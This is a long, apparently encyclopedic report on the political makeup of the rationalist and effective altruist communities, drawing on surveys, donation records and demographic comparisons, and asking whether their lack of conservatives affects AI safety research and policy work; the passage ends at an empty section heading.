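# Political homogeneity in the rationalist and effective altruist communities and its possible effects on AI safety research

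## The communities, their place in AI safety, and the dispute

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. In alignment research, the technical part of the field, researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the field grew out of two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists gathered around a few blogs in the late 2000s to learn how to reason better. The effective altruists, who took that name in 2011, use evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways to do the most good. Self-described conservatives are very rare in both communities, and people in and around the field disagree about why, and about whether this harms AI safety.

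### The rationalists and the effective altruists

The founding texts of the rationalist community are the Sequences, a long series of blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, whose main themes include Bayesian inference and cognitive bias. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a forum that spun off from the group blog Overcoming Bias and is still the community's main meeting place online. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander started another blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. The worry about AI predates the Sequences and these sites. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under an earlier name, in 2000.

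Effective altruism (EA) developed in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its first organisation, Giving What We Can, asked members to pledge a substantial part of their income to effective charities. In the first year, 64 people joined, pledging $21 million in total. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly launched a careers-advice project that became 80,000 Hours. The people involved still had no name for themselves, and in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* MacAskill recalls complaining in October 2011 about "do-gooder", the term then in use. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* dates the new name to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people voted on what to call the umbrella charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

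Not everyone accepts the Oxford account. Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong writer, objected to the claim that EA grew mainly out of Giving What We Can. Others said that LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell had already drawn together many of the same people around much the same ideas before the name "effective altruism" existed.

The two communities still differ in purpose. Rationalists share an interest in a way of thinking, and a rationalist need not care about charity at all. Effective altruists share the project of putting money and careers where they do the most good, and AI is only one of the causes they support. In the movement's 2024 survey, about 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty, which had been the clear leader in 2015. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in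 AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has for many years received much more money. In the 2024 survey, the most engaged members also rated AI risk higher than the less engaged did. The part of EA that feeds AI safety therefore probably resembles the movement's core more than its average member, so surveys of the whole movement may not represent the field accurately.

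Neither community has a clear boundary. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a public-radio guide of September 2026 to the factions in the debate, lists Yudkowsky among well-known effective altruists, although he belongs to the rationalist community. According to AFP, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was a key figure in EA's early days and now keeps his distance from it. Many people call themselves "EA-adjacent" or "rationalist-adjacent". Any count of the conservatives in these communities depends on which of these people are treated as members.

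### How they supplied AI safety, and how far it has outgrown them

Rationalists and effective altruists gave AI safety its early ideas, many of its recruits and much of its money. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study, describes four mechanisms that developed and spread the field's core concepts: online community-building (careers advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The two communities built much of this outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by creating their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps also gave up some of its strengths.

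Newcomers to AI safety now usually enter through a fellowship, where junior people do research under a mentor for several weeks or months. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but about 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish one in 2026. MATS, one of the most prestigious, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation. University student groups also bring people into the field. Jobs outside research, in operations and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field), often require someone who already knows the organisations and the people, and generalists without research skills have the best chance through personal connections. Hiring through personal connections tends to reproduce a network's existing mix of people, including their politics, even if nobody intends it.

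The money came from a few funders. By far the largest has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sam Bankman-Fried was another major source until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Among AI safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy and 10 acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder. Only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in AI safety, so any blind spots in that group, political or otherwise, could affect much of the field.

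But the field has been growing fast, and increasingly from elsewhere. In 2022 roughly 400 people worked full time at organisations devoted to AI safety. By 2025 about 1,100 did, some 600 of them in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The 2025 figure is very likely an undercount, because it leaves out a number of Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office are now among the larger employers.

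Conference papers show the same thing more sharply:

| | 2019 | 2026 (two of the three conferences) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers accepted | 9 | 999 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| Safety papers with a traceable tie to a dedicated safety organisation, programme or funder | 5 of 9 | 150 of the 954 with retrievable full text |

By this count, the share of papers involving the dedicated organisations and funders fell from over half to about one in six. A language model sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts, and the category is broad enough to include a lot of work on adversarial robustness by people who may never have thought about extinction. The list of organisations includes Google DeepMind and university institutes, so a tie to one of them doesn't prove a tie to EA, and a professor with no such tie may still read LessWrong regularly. The count also omits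 reports and blog posts, which make up much of the communities' own output. Still, these figures make it hard to treat AI safety researchers and the rationalists and effective altruists as the same group. The two communities probably still have the most influence in work on the most extreme risks.

### The norm against partisan argument

Both communities have an unusual habit of avoiding party politics, which goes back to Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). Yudkowsky argues that people bring instincts for combat to politics because the losing side of a political argument in small ancestral groups could be killed. Once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it. Even scientists who weigh evidence calmly at work do this.

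The advice is narrower than the title suggests. Yudkowsky advises anyone making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from contemporary politics, and to use Louis XVI as the example rather than a sitting politician if the point is political. He asks people to resist the pleasure of a gratuitous dig at the other side, but says he is not asking them to be apolitical.

Yudkowsky's main example comes from AI. A standard exercise in nonmonotonic reasoning, where a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, is to decide whether Nixon is a pacifist, given that Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both. Yudkowsky asks whether the example was meant to make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses and "discourage them from entering the field". He adds that some of his readers may be Republicans and, in a footnote, that he is neither a Republican nor a Democrat.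 So the text behind the norm already included the worry that careless partisanship would drive conservatives out of AI, and the norm partly served to protect them.

In practice, Yudkowsky's advice grew into a broader discouragement of political discussion. When a newcomer, Madeven1335 (2020), asked LessWrong *Where does this community lean politically?*, readers voted the question down to minus ten. Two people answered. Rafael Harth described a "soft ban" on political talk and thought silent downvotes were a bad way to enforce it. Viliam explained that regulars may be forgiven an occasional political remark, but people who come to argue about politics are unwelcome. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an August 2025 post on the EA Forum, grants that Yudkowsky's advice was modest but says the slogan has pushed many effective altruists away from the subject. It argues that the US government may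 be the most consequential actor for every cause the movement cares about, and that a community that discusses it only in private will understand it badly.

The norm seems to have mixed effects on political narrowness. It spares conservative members the daily jabs they might get in many other workplaces, but it also means that members rarely learn each other's views, so a lopsided membership can go unnoticed for years. Someone also has to decide what counts as politics. If nearly everyone shares an opinion, it can pass for common sense, and the person who disputes it seems to be the one bringing up politics. Viliam partly concedes this point in the case of religion. The forum treats it as settled that nothing supernatural exists, and he acknowledges that religious people may feel uncomfortable there.

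### The claim, link by link

The quarrel over conservatives is older than the current fight over AI. In January 2020 a post now listed under *Electoral politics* on the EA Forum asked whether effective altruists should be more welcoming to thoughtful Republicans. It has had a far larger audience since 2026, when the Trump administration began to attack EA by name. People on both sides tend to argue about a single proposition, but the proposition has four parts:

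1. The rationalist and EA communities are politically homogeneous, meaning that their views span a much narrower range than those of the population from which they could recruit.
2. Hostility helps to make them so: members treat people with the wrong politics in ways that deter them or drive them out.
3. AI safety, because it draws on these communities, lacks conservatives.
4. The lack harms its research or its policy work.

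Any of these can be false while the others are true. Whether a group is homogeneous depends on whom it is compared with. A group can look very lopsided next to the American electorate but quite ordinary next to young programmers and philosophy graduates in San Francisco, Oxford and London. If those are the people it could realistically recruit, it is not homogeneous in the relevant sense.

A community can have hardly any conservatives without being hostile to them. Selection alone could explain the shortage, if conservatives are less likely to hear of the group, find it attractive or qualify for it. A secular movement that recruits at elite universities would start with few conservatives however its members treated them. Members could also treat a few conservatives badly with almost no effect on the overall numbers.

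The politics of the rationalist and effective altruist communities were a much more reliable guide to the politics of AI safety researchers in 2015 than they are now. If most new researchers come through ordinary computer-science departments, the field's politics will follow those departments, whatever the politics of LessWrong. The field might still have few conservatives, but the rationalists and effective altruists would not be the cause.

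Whether political homogeneity does harm may well have different answers for research and policy work. A researcher's political views may not affect how well she can interpret the inside of a neural network, but they could easily influence which risks she thinks are worth studying, and they probably affect how a Republican senator's staff receive her.

The argument also depends less on hostility than people on both sides tend to assume. If the field lacks conservatives and suffers for it, it does so whether they were driven away or never came. The cause does affect the remedy, since existing members would need to behave better if they drove conservatives away, but the field would need to recruit in other places if conservatives never came.

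Four positions recur. The first is that the skew is a liability. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and lobbies Republicans, reports in *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) that over 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers it surveyed did not call themselves conservative, and it wants more "genuine conservatives" to explain AI's risks to lawmakers. The second is that the skew is a harmless by-product of selection and matters no more than the field's surplus of mathematicians. The third is that the labels misdescribe the people, because "not conservative" also covers libertarians and centrists, and Viliam expects members who use a familiar label to hold a more contrarian version of the view behind it. The fourth is that the debate focuses on the wrong missing groups, and that AI safety actually lacks enough ordinary citizens or enough people on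 the left. A commenter in *Has EA given up on politics* laments that EA has a bad reputation on the left even though most of its members lean left.

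## What surveys and donation records show about political views

Conservatives make up a few percent of respondents in nearly every survey of these communities. The EA Survey polls effective altruists every year or two. A volunteer runs an unofficial census of LessWrong and writes up the answers, as in *2022 Survey Results*. Scott Alexander surveys readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX). His summary, *ACX Survey Results 2025*, has no left-right table, so the ACX figures below come from *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, in which the organiser of the LessWrong census compared ACX readers with the American public. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports results for alignment researchers separately.

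| Survey | Respondents | Question | Left | Centre | Libertarian | Right or conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey 2022 | 3,567 | Position from left to right, with libertarian as a separate choice | 76.6% | about 8% | about 6% | 2.9% |
| EA Survey 2024 | 2,078 | Same | 70% | 11.9% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| LessWrong 2014 | 1,503 | One of five labels | Liberal 27.7%, social democrat 38.9% | No such option | 25.2% | 4.5% |
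| LessWrong 2022 (*2022 Survey Results*) | 186 | One label from a longer list, or a write-in | Liberal 27.3%, social democrat 16.4% | No such option | 33.9% | 1.8% |
| LessWrong 2023 | 558 | One label from a longer list | Liberal 32.3%, social democrat 22.3% | No such option | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| LessWrong 2024 | 279 | Same | Liberal 36.4%, social democrat 17.8% | No such option | 27.5% | 5.0% |
| ACX 2025 (*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*) | 5,975 | Political affiliation, recoded as American parties | "Democratic" 65% | "Independent" 3% | Part of "other" (22%) | "Republican" 10% |
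| AE Studio 2024, effective altruists | about 250 | Political identification | Progressive, about 80% | Not reported | Not reported | 2 people |
| AE Studio 2024, alignment researchers | about 125 | Same | Progressive, about 55% | Not reported | Not reported | 4 people |

### Effective altruists

The EA Survey lets respondents place themselves on the left, centre left, centre, centre right or right, or choose "libertarian" or "other". The organisers later broke down the 2022 answers of the roughly nine in ten respondents whom they could identify by account or email address. Of the 2,728 people in that group who gave a political position, 1,013 chose left, 1,083 centre left, 210 centre, 61 centre right, 18 right, 152 libertarian and 191 other.

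Some sources give a lower figure for 2022, 63.6% left-leaning. Its total includes people who skipped the question, which lowers every group's share. The 76.6% in the table is better for comparing left with right.

Some of those who didn't answer the question may be conservatives who thought their views would be unwelcome. In the same group, 197 people ticked "prefer not to answer", well over twice as many as placed themselves right of centre. Even if all 197 were right-leaning, the right would make up only about 9% of the group, or 12% if the 87 who left the question blank were also right-leaning. The true figure is probably much closer to 3%, since people decline to state their politics for many reasons.

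By 2024 the left-leaning share had fallen to 70% and the right-leaning share had risen to 4.5%. Part of the change came from individual members who moved from "left" to "centre left". Part of it may also be noise, because the left's share in 2022 was above the trend of the three surveys before it, as one reader of the results pointed out. Between 80 and 100 respondents were right-leaning in each year, but the 2024 survey had about 1,500 fewer respondents, so a similar number of people made up a larger share.

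The EA Survey has asked about politics since 2014, except in 2020. Over that decade, the share of respondents on the centre-left rose steadily, while the libertarian share fell at first and then held roughly constant. The organisers rotate the questions on politics, religion and diet to save space, so not every edition has new data on political views. They planned the next full survey for 2026.

### Rationalists

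Libertarians are much more common on LessWrong than in the EA Survey, making up 25.2% of LessWrong respondents in both 2014 and 2023. Few LessWrong respondents in either year described themselves as conservative.

The census offers only weak evidence that rationalists have moved to the right, as some people in and around the community believe. The combined share of respondents who chose liberal, social democrat, socialist, green or communist was about 67% in 2014, 65% in 2023 and 63% in 2024. It was lower in 2022, at about 52%, but only 165 people answered the political question that year. The organiser had also mistakenly let respondents write in their own label, which he suspected split the vote of the larger groups. When he removed the write-in option in 2023, "liberal" overtook "libertarian" as the most common answer.

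The share of conservatives more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 2.0% to 5.0%. Their number rose only from 10 to 13, but the 2024 sample was half the size. If the 2024 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would put the true share between about 3% and 8%. Another three people chose "reactionary" in 2024, bringing the total to 16. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) collected newer responses until January 2026, with an analysis planned for later that month.

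Joke answers are a concern with groups this small. Alexander's "Lizardman constant" refers to the few percent of people who will give an absurd answer to almost any poll. The LessWrong organiser tests for such answers. In 2023 he asked for the probability that Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus, and two of 513 people put it at essentially 100%. The joke rate among LessWrong respondents therefore seems to be below 1%, which is too low to account for all ten of that year's conservatives but could account for one or two.

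ACX has a much larger and more casual readership. Of the readers who took the 2025 survey, 12.7% identified outright as rationalists and 11.9% as effective altruists, though many more answered "sorta". The 10% "Republican" share in the table comes from the same survey, but it is hard to interpret because the party names appear to be the analyst's own. ACX asks readers to choose an affiliation from a list that includes libertarian, socialist and neoreactionary, and the analyst seems to have counted the liberal and social democratic answers as "Democratic". The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, found 28% Democrats, 26% Republicans and 44% independents in 2024. Only 3% of ACX respondents were classified as independents, which probably reflects the answer options more than any unusual loyalty to parties.

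The same analysis also tried to put both groups on one left-right scale. The ACX survey uses ten points and the General Social Survey uses seven, so, at a language model's suggestion, the analysis ranked the ACX readers against each other and spread those ranks across the seven points. This method places the middle ACX reader at "moderate" regardless of her views, so the chart can't show whether ACX readers are further left than other people. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* describes the method as statistically unsound. It also warns that a novice produced most of the analysis with AI-written code, so the 10% is best treated as a rough figure.

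In 2025, 7.4% of ACX readers rated Donald Trump 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of favourability. The figure was 4.3% in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024), which had almost the same number of respondents (5,981). If nearly everyone answered the question, about 440 readers viewed Trump favourably in 2025, many times the number of conservatives in the LessWrong and AE Studio samples combined. Some of those readers might make good recruits for AI safety.

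The ACX survey also shows how misleading impressions of a community can be. Alexander had thought his commenters wanted ever tougher punishments for crime. But 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. Commenters evidently differ from the blog's readers as a whole. An outsider who judges rationalists by their comment sections may well place them on the right, while a conservative insider who goes by the survey will place them on the left.

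### Alignment researchers

AE Studio's survey, unlike those above, separates people who work on AI safety from people who donate to malaria charities or just like the blog, so it matters more for this report's question than the larger samples. AE Studio recruited respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents counted as alignment researchers only if they held a grant for alignment work at the time, and as effective altruists only if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause other than technical alignment.

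About 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the effective altruists. Four alignment researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative. AE Studio's figure of over 98% who were not conservative combines the two groups, and the figure for alignment researchers alone is about 97%.

The 25-point difference on the progressive side is more informative than the difference between four people and two. Close to half of the alignment researchers were neither progressive nor conservative. AE Studio groups a variety of other views, including many unusual write-in labels, as "other". The alignment field therefore has almost no conservatives, but it is not uniformly progressive.

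If four in 125 of the roughly 600 people who did technical safety work full time in 2025 were conservative, as among the respondents, that would be about 20 people. The sample is so small that, given the margin of error, the number could be anywhere from about 8 to nearly 50. Even that range assumes the respondents were a random sample, which they were not.

The sample reached well into the field. About 18% of the alignment researchers led or helped to lead an organisation, and the researchers who named an employer included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR. But everyone came through the two communities' own forums, so the many safety researchers who never open LessWrong had little chance of seeing the survey. It is good evidence about the part of the field closest to the rationalists and effective altruists, but it can't show how many conservatives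 work in the rest. It also left out people in AI policy unless they answered as effective altruists.

AE Studio went beyond labels and gave both groups a questionnaire on moral values, which it scored on three scales:

- Traditionalism covers respect for authority, loyalty and established customs.
- Compassion covers empathy, care for the vulnerable and fairness according to need.
- Liberty covers personal freedom, the right to private wealth and resistance to government control.

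Alignment researchers and effective altruists both scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Their scores on liberty were spread around the middle, with alignment researchers leaning towards it and effective altruists leaning slightly away. So alignment researchers differ from each other a good deal on how far government should reach, one of the main disputes between American parties, but much less on tradition.

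These values also had some connection with opinions about AI. AE Studio trained a simple machine-learning model to predict researchers' positions from their personality and values, and it did better than chance. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of responses to the statement in favour of pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio describes the work as exploratory, and a predictor in such a model need not be a cause. Still, the result is a modest reason to think that views on policy might differ in a field with a different mix of people.

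### What the samples can and can't support

Nobody knows the true composition of either community. Pollsters who survey the American public can check their samples against the census and give more weight to underrepresented groups, but there is no equivalent of the census for effective altruists or rationalists. The EA Survey's organisers acknowledge that they can't tell how representative their respondents are, and they suspect that less engaged members answer less often. If those members are more conservative than the core, the survey understates the share of conservatives in the wider movement, though perhaps not among the people who run organisations and make grants.

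The number of people who take the LessWrong census depends heavily on how much its organiser promotes it. Over 3,000 people took it in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. In 2023 he tested which places to post the link worked best. Three-quarters of respondents found it on LessWrong, one in six on Discord and a few through a podcast. The next year he was busy in December, promoted it less and got half as many responses. A change of a few percentage points between two surveys may therefore reflect where the link appeared rather than any change in the community.

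The answer options have changed too. In 2014 LessWrong users chose from five labels, and 38.9% chose social democrat. In 2023 only 22.3% did, but the list also offered socialist, green, anarchist and syndicalist, which together drew about 15%. The longer list could explain most of the apparent decline. ACX reworded its "neoreactionary" option in 2022, which makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable for that group. None of the LessWrong lists in the table had a centrist option. When the 2023 census let respondents write in a label separately, seventeen people wrote "centrist" and another sixteen wrote some version of "none".

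Political labels also mean different things in different countries, and only about half of LessWrong's respondents live in the United States. An Australian or Dutch reader may take "liberal" to mean support for free markets, while an American takes it to mean the left wing of the Democratic Party or something near it. The terms "left" and "right" are only slightly more consistent across countries. A Dutch effective altruist who commented on the 2022 EA results thought it absurd to call the American Democrats left-wing at all, since they seemed to her to cover everything short of the far right. If enough Europeans think as she does, some people who call themselves centrists would vote for the American left.

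The data also contain some basic errors. *2022 Survey Results* prints two different tables of American party registration, one with 2 Republicans among 53 respondents and the other with 7 among 66. It also prints the voting figures twice, with the yes and no answers swapped. Outsiders can check only part of the ACX data, because Alexander removes some political questions from the public files to protect readers who could get into trouble for honest answers.

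These faults make the surveys useless for measuring a difference between, say, 40% and 45%. But the scarcity of conservatives is a much larger effect, and it appears in samples that different people recruited in different ways over ten years, with different questions. If 20% of engaged effective altruists were conservative, conservatives would have to be avoiding both the EA Survey, at several times the rate of everyone else, and AE Studio's survey. Some conservatives surely do avoid surveys, but it's hard to believe that so many do.

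### Whether the labels mislead

The share of conservatives depends on whether libertarians are counted as part of the right, as they are in much American commentary. If they are, the right made up about 29% of LessWrong survey respondents in 2023 and 34% in 2024, and about 12% of EA Survey respondents in 2024. By this measure, rationalists are a fairly mixed group with a left-wing majority, and only effective altruists are lopsided.

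The issue questions in the 2022 LessWrong survey suggest what sort of people these are. Respondents answered on scales from 1 to 5:

- On immigration, where 5 meant open borders or close to it, the average was 4.1.
- On abortion, where 5 meant pro-choice, it was 4.2.
- On taxes, where 5 meant higher, it was 2.7.
- On the minimum wage, where 5 meant higher, it was 2.8.
- On a basic income, where 5 meant strong support, it was 3.7.

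This combination of views is liberal on personal freedom and near the centre, or slightly to the right of it, on taxes and wages. A free-market Republican of the 1990s would find the economic views familiar. Republicans who care most about the border or abortion are more typical today, and they would find hardly anyone who agrees with them on those issues. Libertarians add variety on economic questions, but they don't add the perspectives of religious or nationalist conservatives. Whether they could represent AI safety to Republicans probably depends on which Republicans.

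Political labels and party registration don't match neatly either. If the second of the two party tables for 2022 is correct, the survey had more registered Republicans (seven) than self-described conservatives (three), even though the count of conservatives included respondents from every country. Some people evidently vote for the right without calling themselves conservative, but the numbers are far too small to estimate how many.

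When the 2022 EA survey results came out, one effective altruist argued that the leftward skew was an artefact of how respondents label themselves. He said the movement's many educated urban professionals choose "left" or "centre left" to signal which group they belong to, but actually believe in technocratic liberalism, meaning expert government, open markets and universal moral concern. He placed them with the liberal Republicans of Nelson Rockefeller's day, the centrist Democrats of the 1990s and Britain's Liberal Democrats, and well apart from the supporters of Roosevelt's New Deal. Another reader thought this sounded right but asked why so many people chose "left" rather than "centre left". In that survey, 37% of those who gave a position chose "left".

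For rationalists the claim holds up fairly well. The 2023 LessWrong census asked people how far they agreed with a series of political statements, again from 1 to 5. The average was 4.6 for the statement that genetically modified crops will make farming more effective, but only 2.3 for the statement that people should eat local food to save the environment. Respondents rated climate science as critically important (3.9), yet they doubted that government is good at weighing costs and benefits (2.0). They also leaned very slightly towards agreeing that a "woke culture" has taken over academia and suppresses dissent (3.2). These answers describe people who trust science and markets more than the state or the activist left. The low score for government doesn't match the word "technocratic" well, though, and "liberal" seems to fit better.

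For effective altruists the claim looks weaker. In AE Studio's questionnaire, they scored higher than alignment researchers on compassion and leaned slightly away from liberty, the scale that includes property rights and suspicion of government. Over a third of them chose "left" in 2022, though fewer did in 2024. Some may have used the word loosely, but the answers probably reflect real left-wing views, because a large share chose "left" and the group's values are consistent with that.

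Critics on the left complain instead that effective altruism is itself a conservative project. In a 2015 review of one of MacAskill's books, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued that a movement that asks what each individual can do with a marginal pound will tend to leave the institutions that produce poverty as they are. Later critics have also objected to the movement's reliance on billionaires. "Conservative" here means accepting the present economic order, which lifelong Democratic voters can do, so the charge doesn't contradict the surveys.

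LessWrong users' views of the radical left give the charge some support. The 2024 census asked which political identity they found hardest to empathise with. Communists came first with 22.3%, followed by reactionaries with 21.9%, conservatives with 10.2%, liberals with 3.3%, libertarians with 1.9% and social democrats with 0.9%. The community is therefore most comfortable with views between social democracy and libertarianism, less comfortable with conservatism, and least comfortable with the two ends of the spectrum. It's a bit surprising that more respondents didn't choose conservatives, given how few conservatives took the census. But respondents could pick only one identity, so some who chose communists or reactionaries may also have found conservatives hard to empathise with.

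A harsher version of the left's complaint holds that rationalists make room for the far right. Between 1% and 2% of LessWrong respondents identified as reactionary in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but counting them may miss part of what the critics object to. The 2022 census also asked respondents to rate "human biodiversity", a phrase used mostly by people who believe that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. The average rating was 2.9, close to neutral, and at least a quarter of those who answered gave it a 4 or 5. Most progressives elsewhere would find that alarming. It also shows that respondents can choose a left-wing or libertarian label and still hold a view that few people on the left would accept.

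Conservatives are scarce in these communities even if the left-leaning majority are better described as technocrats or as defenders of the economic order. Their absence is clearer in the data on religion than in the data on politics. Among ACX readers in 2025, 77% were atheists or agnostics, while 73% of the American public professed some faith. In the 2022 EA Survey, about 80% were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. On LessWrong in 2024, 11 of 275 people called themselves committed theists. Together with the low scores on traditionalism, these figures suggest that the communities especially lack conservatives whose politics are based on faith, family and inherited custom.

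### Donation records

The evidence so far is self-reported. Political donations are a check on it, because donors spend their own money and, in the United States, larger donations are public record. Federal law requires campaigns to report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle. The Federal Election Commission publishes these reports, and OpenSecrets, a non-profit research group, sorts them by employer, so anyone can look up how a company's staff divided their donations between the parties.

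A researcher could check the surveys against donation records by listing the main safety organisations and the safety teams at AI companies, then collecting the donations of everyone who named them as an employer. The researcher would count donors on each side as well as dollars, because one rich executive can give more than a hundred engineers combined. There seems to be no careful published tally of this kind for safety organisations as a group. Totals for a whole AI company are easier to get, but they mix safety researchers with salespeople and lawyers, and the public files rarely show which team a donor works on.

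Even a careful tally of donation records would miss a lot. Foreign citizens without US permanent residence cannot legally donate, which excludes much of an international workforce, along with everyone in London and Oxford who isn't American. Most small donors don't appear in the itemised reports. Grant-funded researchers often have no employer to list, or list a university or themselves. People who hope to work in government have a reason not to donate, because a donation to one party can count against them when the other is in power. A libertarian who dislikes both parties may give to neither, so the records would tend to make any group look more partisan than it is.

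Donors also give for reasons other than shared ideology. A progressive who worries about AI may donate to a Republican who wants to regulate it, and it would be a mistake to count her as a conservative on that basis.

Donation records can be very misleading, as the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, shows. In the 2022 election cycle he gave about $40 million under his own name, nearly all of it to Democrats and allied groups. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave about $24 million, mostly to Republicans. In the records, they appeared to be two donors with different politics. Salame later pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences, after prosecutors showed that company money had paid for donations in his name. After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried claimed that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats and had hidden the Republican share because journalists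 would have reacted badly. His claim is weak evidence, but Salame's plea confirms that the donors named in the records were not always the people whose money it was.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has funded much of the work on AI safety, announced $20 million in donations to help defeat Trump in 2016 and has remained a major Democratic donor. His donations don't show how AI safety researchers vote, but a Republican staffer who looks up the field's funding will find them and probably draw conclusions about the people he funds.

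## Comparisons and follow-up data on who joins and who leaves

Effective altruists are younger, better educated and much less religious than most people, and in the United States all three traits are more common on the left. Comparing effective altruists with Americans of similar age, education and religiosity gives a rough idea of how much selection on these traits can explain the shortage of conservatives. There seem to be no comparable figures for rationalists.

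### Age, education and location

Gallup's *U.S. Political Ideology Steady; Conservatives, Moderates Tie* (2022) provides the most useful base rates, drawn from more than 12,000 telephone interviews in 2021. Interviewers asked people whether their political views were very conservative, conservative, moderate, liberal or very liberal.

| American adults, 2021 | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Liberals per conservative |
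|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 37% | 25% | 0.7 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 23% | 41% | 34% | 1.5 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 33% | 40% | 25% | 0.8 |
| College degree only | 31% | 38% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Postgraduates | 27% | 36% | 36% | 1.3 |
| East | 31% | 39% | 29% | 0.9 |
| West | 32% | 38% | 28% | 0.9 |
| Men | 41% | 37% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 42% | 34% | 23% | 0.5 |

The national split hardly changed over the next three years. Gallup's *U.S. Political Parties Historically Polarized Ideologically* reports 37% conservative, 34% moderate and 25% liberal for 2024.

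Of the traits in the table, youth is the most strongly associated with left-wing politics. But half of the respondents to the 2024 EA Survey were 31 or older, and among Americans aged 30 to 49 there were more conservatives than liberals. The figure for the youngest adults also varies between polls. The Week's *Americans under 50 years old are staying liberal as they grow older* reports an earlier poll in which 30% of the youngest adults were liberal and 29% conservative. Morning Consult found that Generation Z had become more moderate by 2024, though it was still among the most liberal groups in the company's polls. A ratio of 1.5 to 1 is therefore a high estimate of the effect of age.

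Education only partly explains why effective altruism has so few conservatives. Americans with a college degree but no postgraduate degree are about as likely to be conservative as liberal, and among postgraduates, liberals outnumber conservatives by only four to three. Elite universities are probably further left, and about 30% of the EA Survey respondents who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25. Even if those universities produced no conservatives and everyone else in the movement had the politics of an average American postgraduate, conservatives would still make up about 19% of effective altruists, several times their actual share.

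The effect of location is harder to judge because many effective altruists live in a few large, left-leaning cities, while Gallup's figures cover broad regions. Its West, for example, includes Utah as well as San Francisco. Even in the two most liberal regions, conservatives slightly outnumber liberals. City-level figures would presumably show a bigger effect, but big cities also attract young graduates, so some of that effect would come from age and education, which have already been counted.

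Two other traits ought to make the movement more conservative. About 69% of respondents in 2024 were men and 75% were white. American men and white Americans are each roughly twice as likely to call themselves conservative as liberal. If effective altruists differed from other Americans only in their sex ratio, about 39% would be conservative and 22% liberal.

### Who has heard of effective altruism

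In 2022, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to have heard of effective altruism, which limits how many could have joined. That April, the EA Survey's organisers polled 6,130 Americans and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Respondents picked the terms they knew from a long list, and anyone who picked "effective altruism" had to explain what it meant. The researchers then sorted the explanations by hand, using a stringent standard that required clear evidence the person had come across the idea and a permissive one that required only a broadly correct explanation.

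Under the stringent standard, 2.9% of Democrats and 1.5% of Republicans had heard of effective altruism, a ratio of about 1.9 to 1. Under the permissive standard, the figures were 7.2% and 4.3%, or about 1.7 to 1. Independents were about as likely as Democrats to have heard of it.

Both ratios are imprecise, because even if 2,000 Republicans had taken part, 1.5% of them would be only 30 people. Some respondents also seem to have looked the term up, since 10.4% of those who met the stringent standard said they recognised "gastronomic realism", an obscure term, compared with 2.8% of the whole sample.

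The gap in awareness between the parties may also be closing. Jamie E and Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, surveyed about 5,600 American adults and found that differences in awareness by party had "leveled out slightly". They estimated awareness at 1–2% of adults by the permissive standard and below 1% by the stringent one. The earlier gap matters more for explaining the current membership, because most members had joined by 2025.

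Whom the existing members know also affects who encounters these communities and who gets hired. One effective altruist argued that a lopsided group would probably stay lopsided even without discrimination and after the original causes had gone, because most people like to be around a fair number of people like themselves.

### Irreligion

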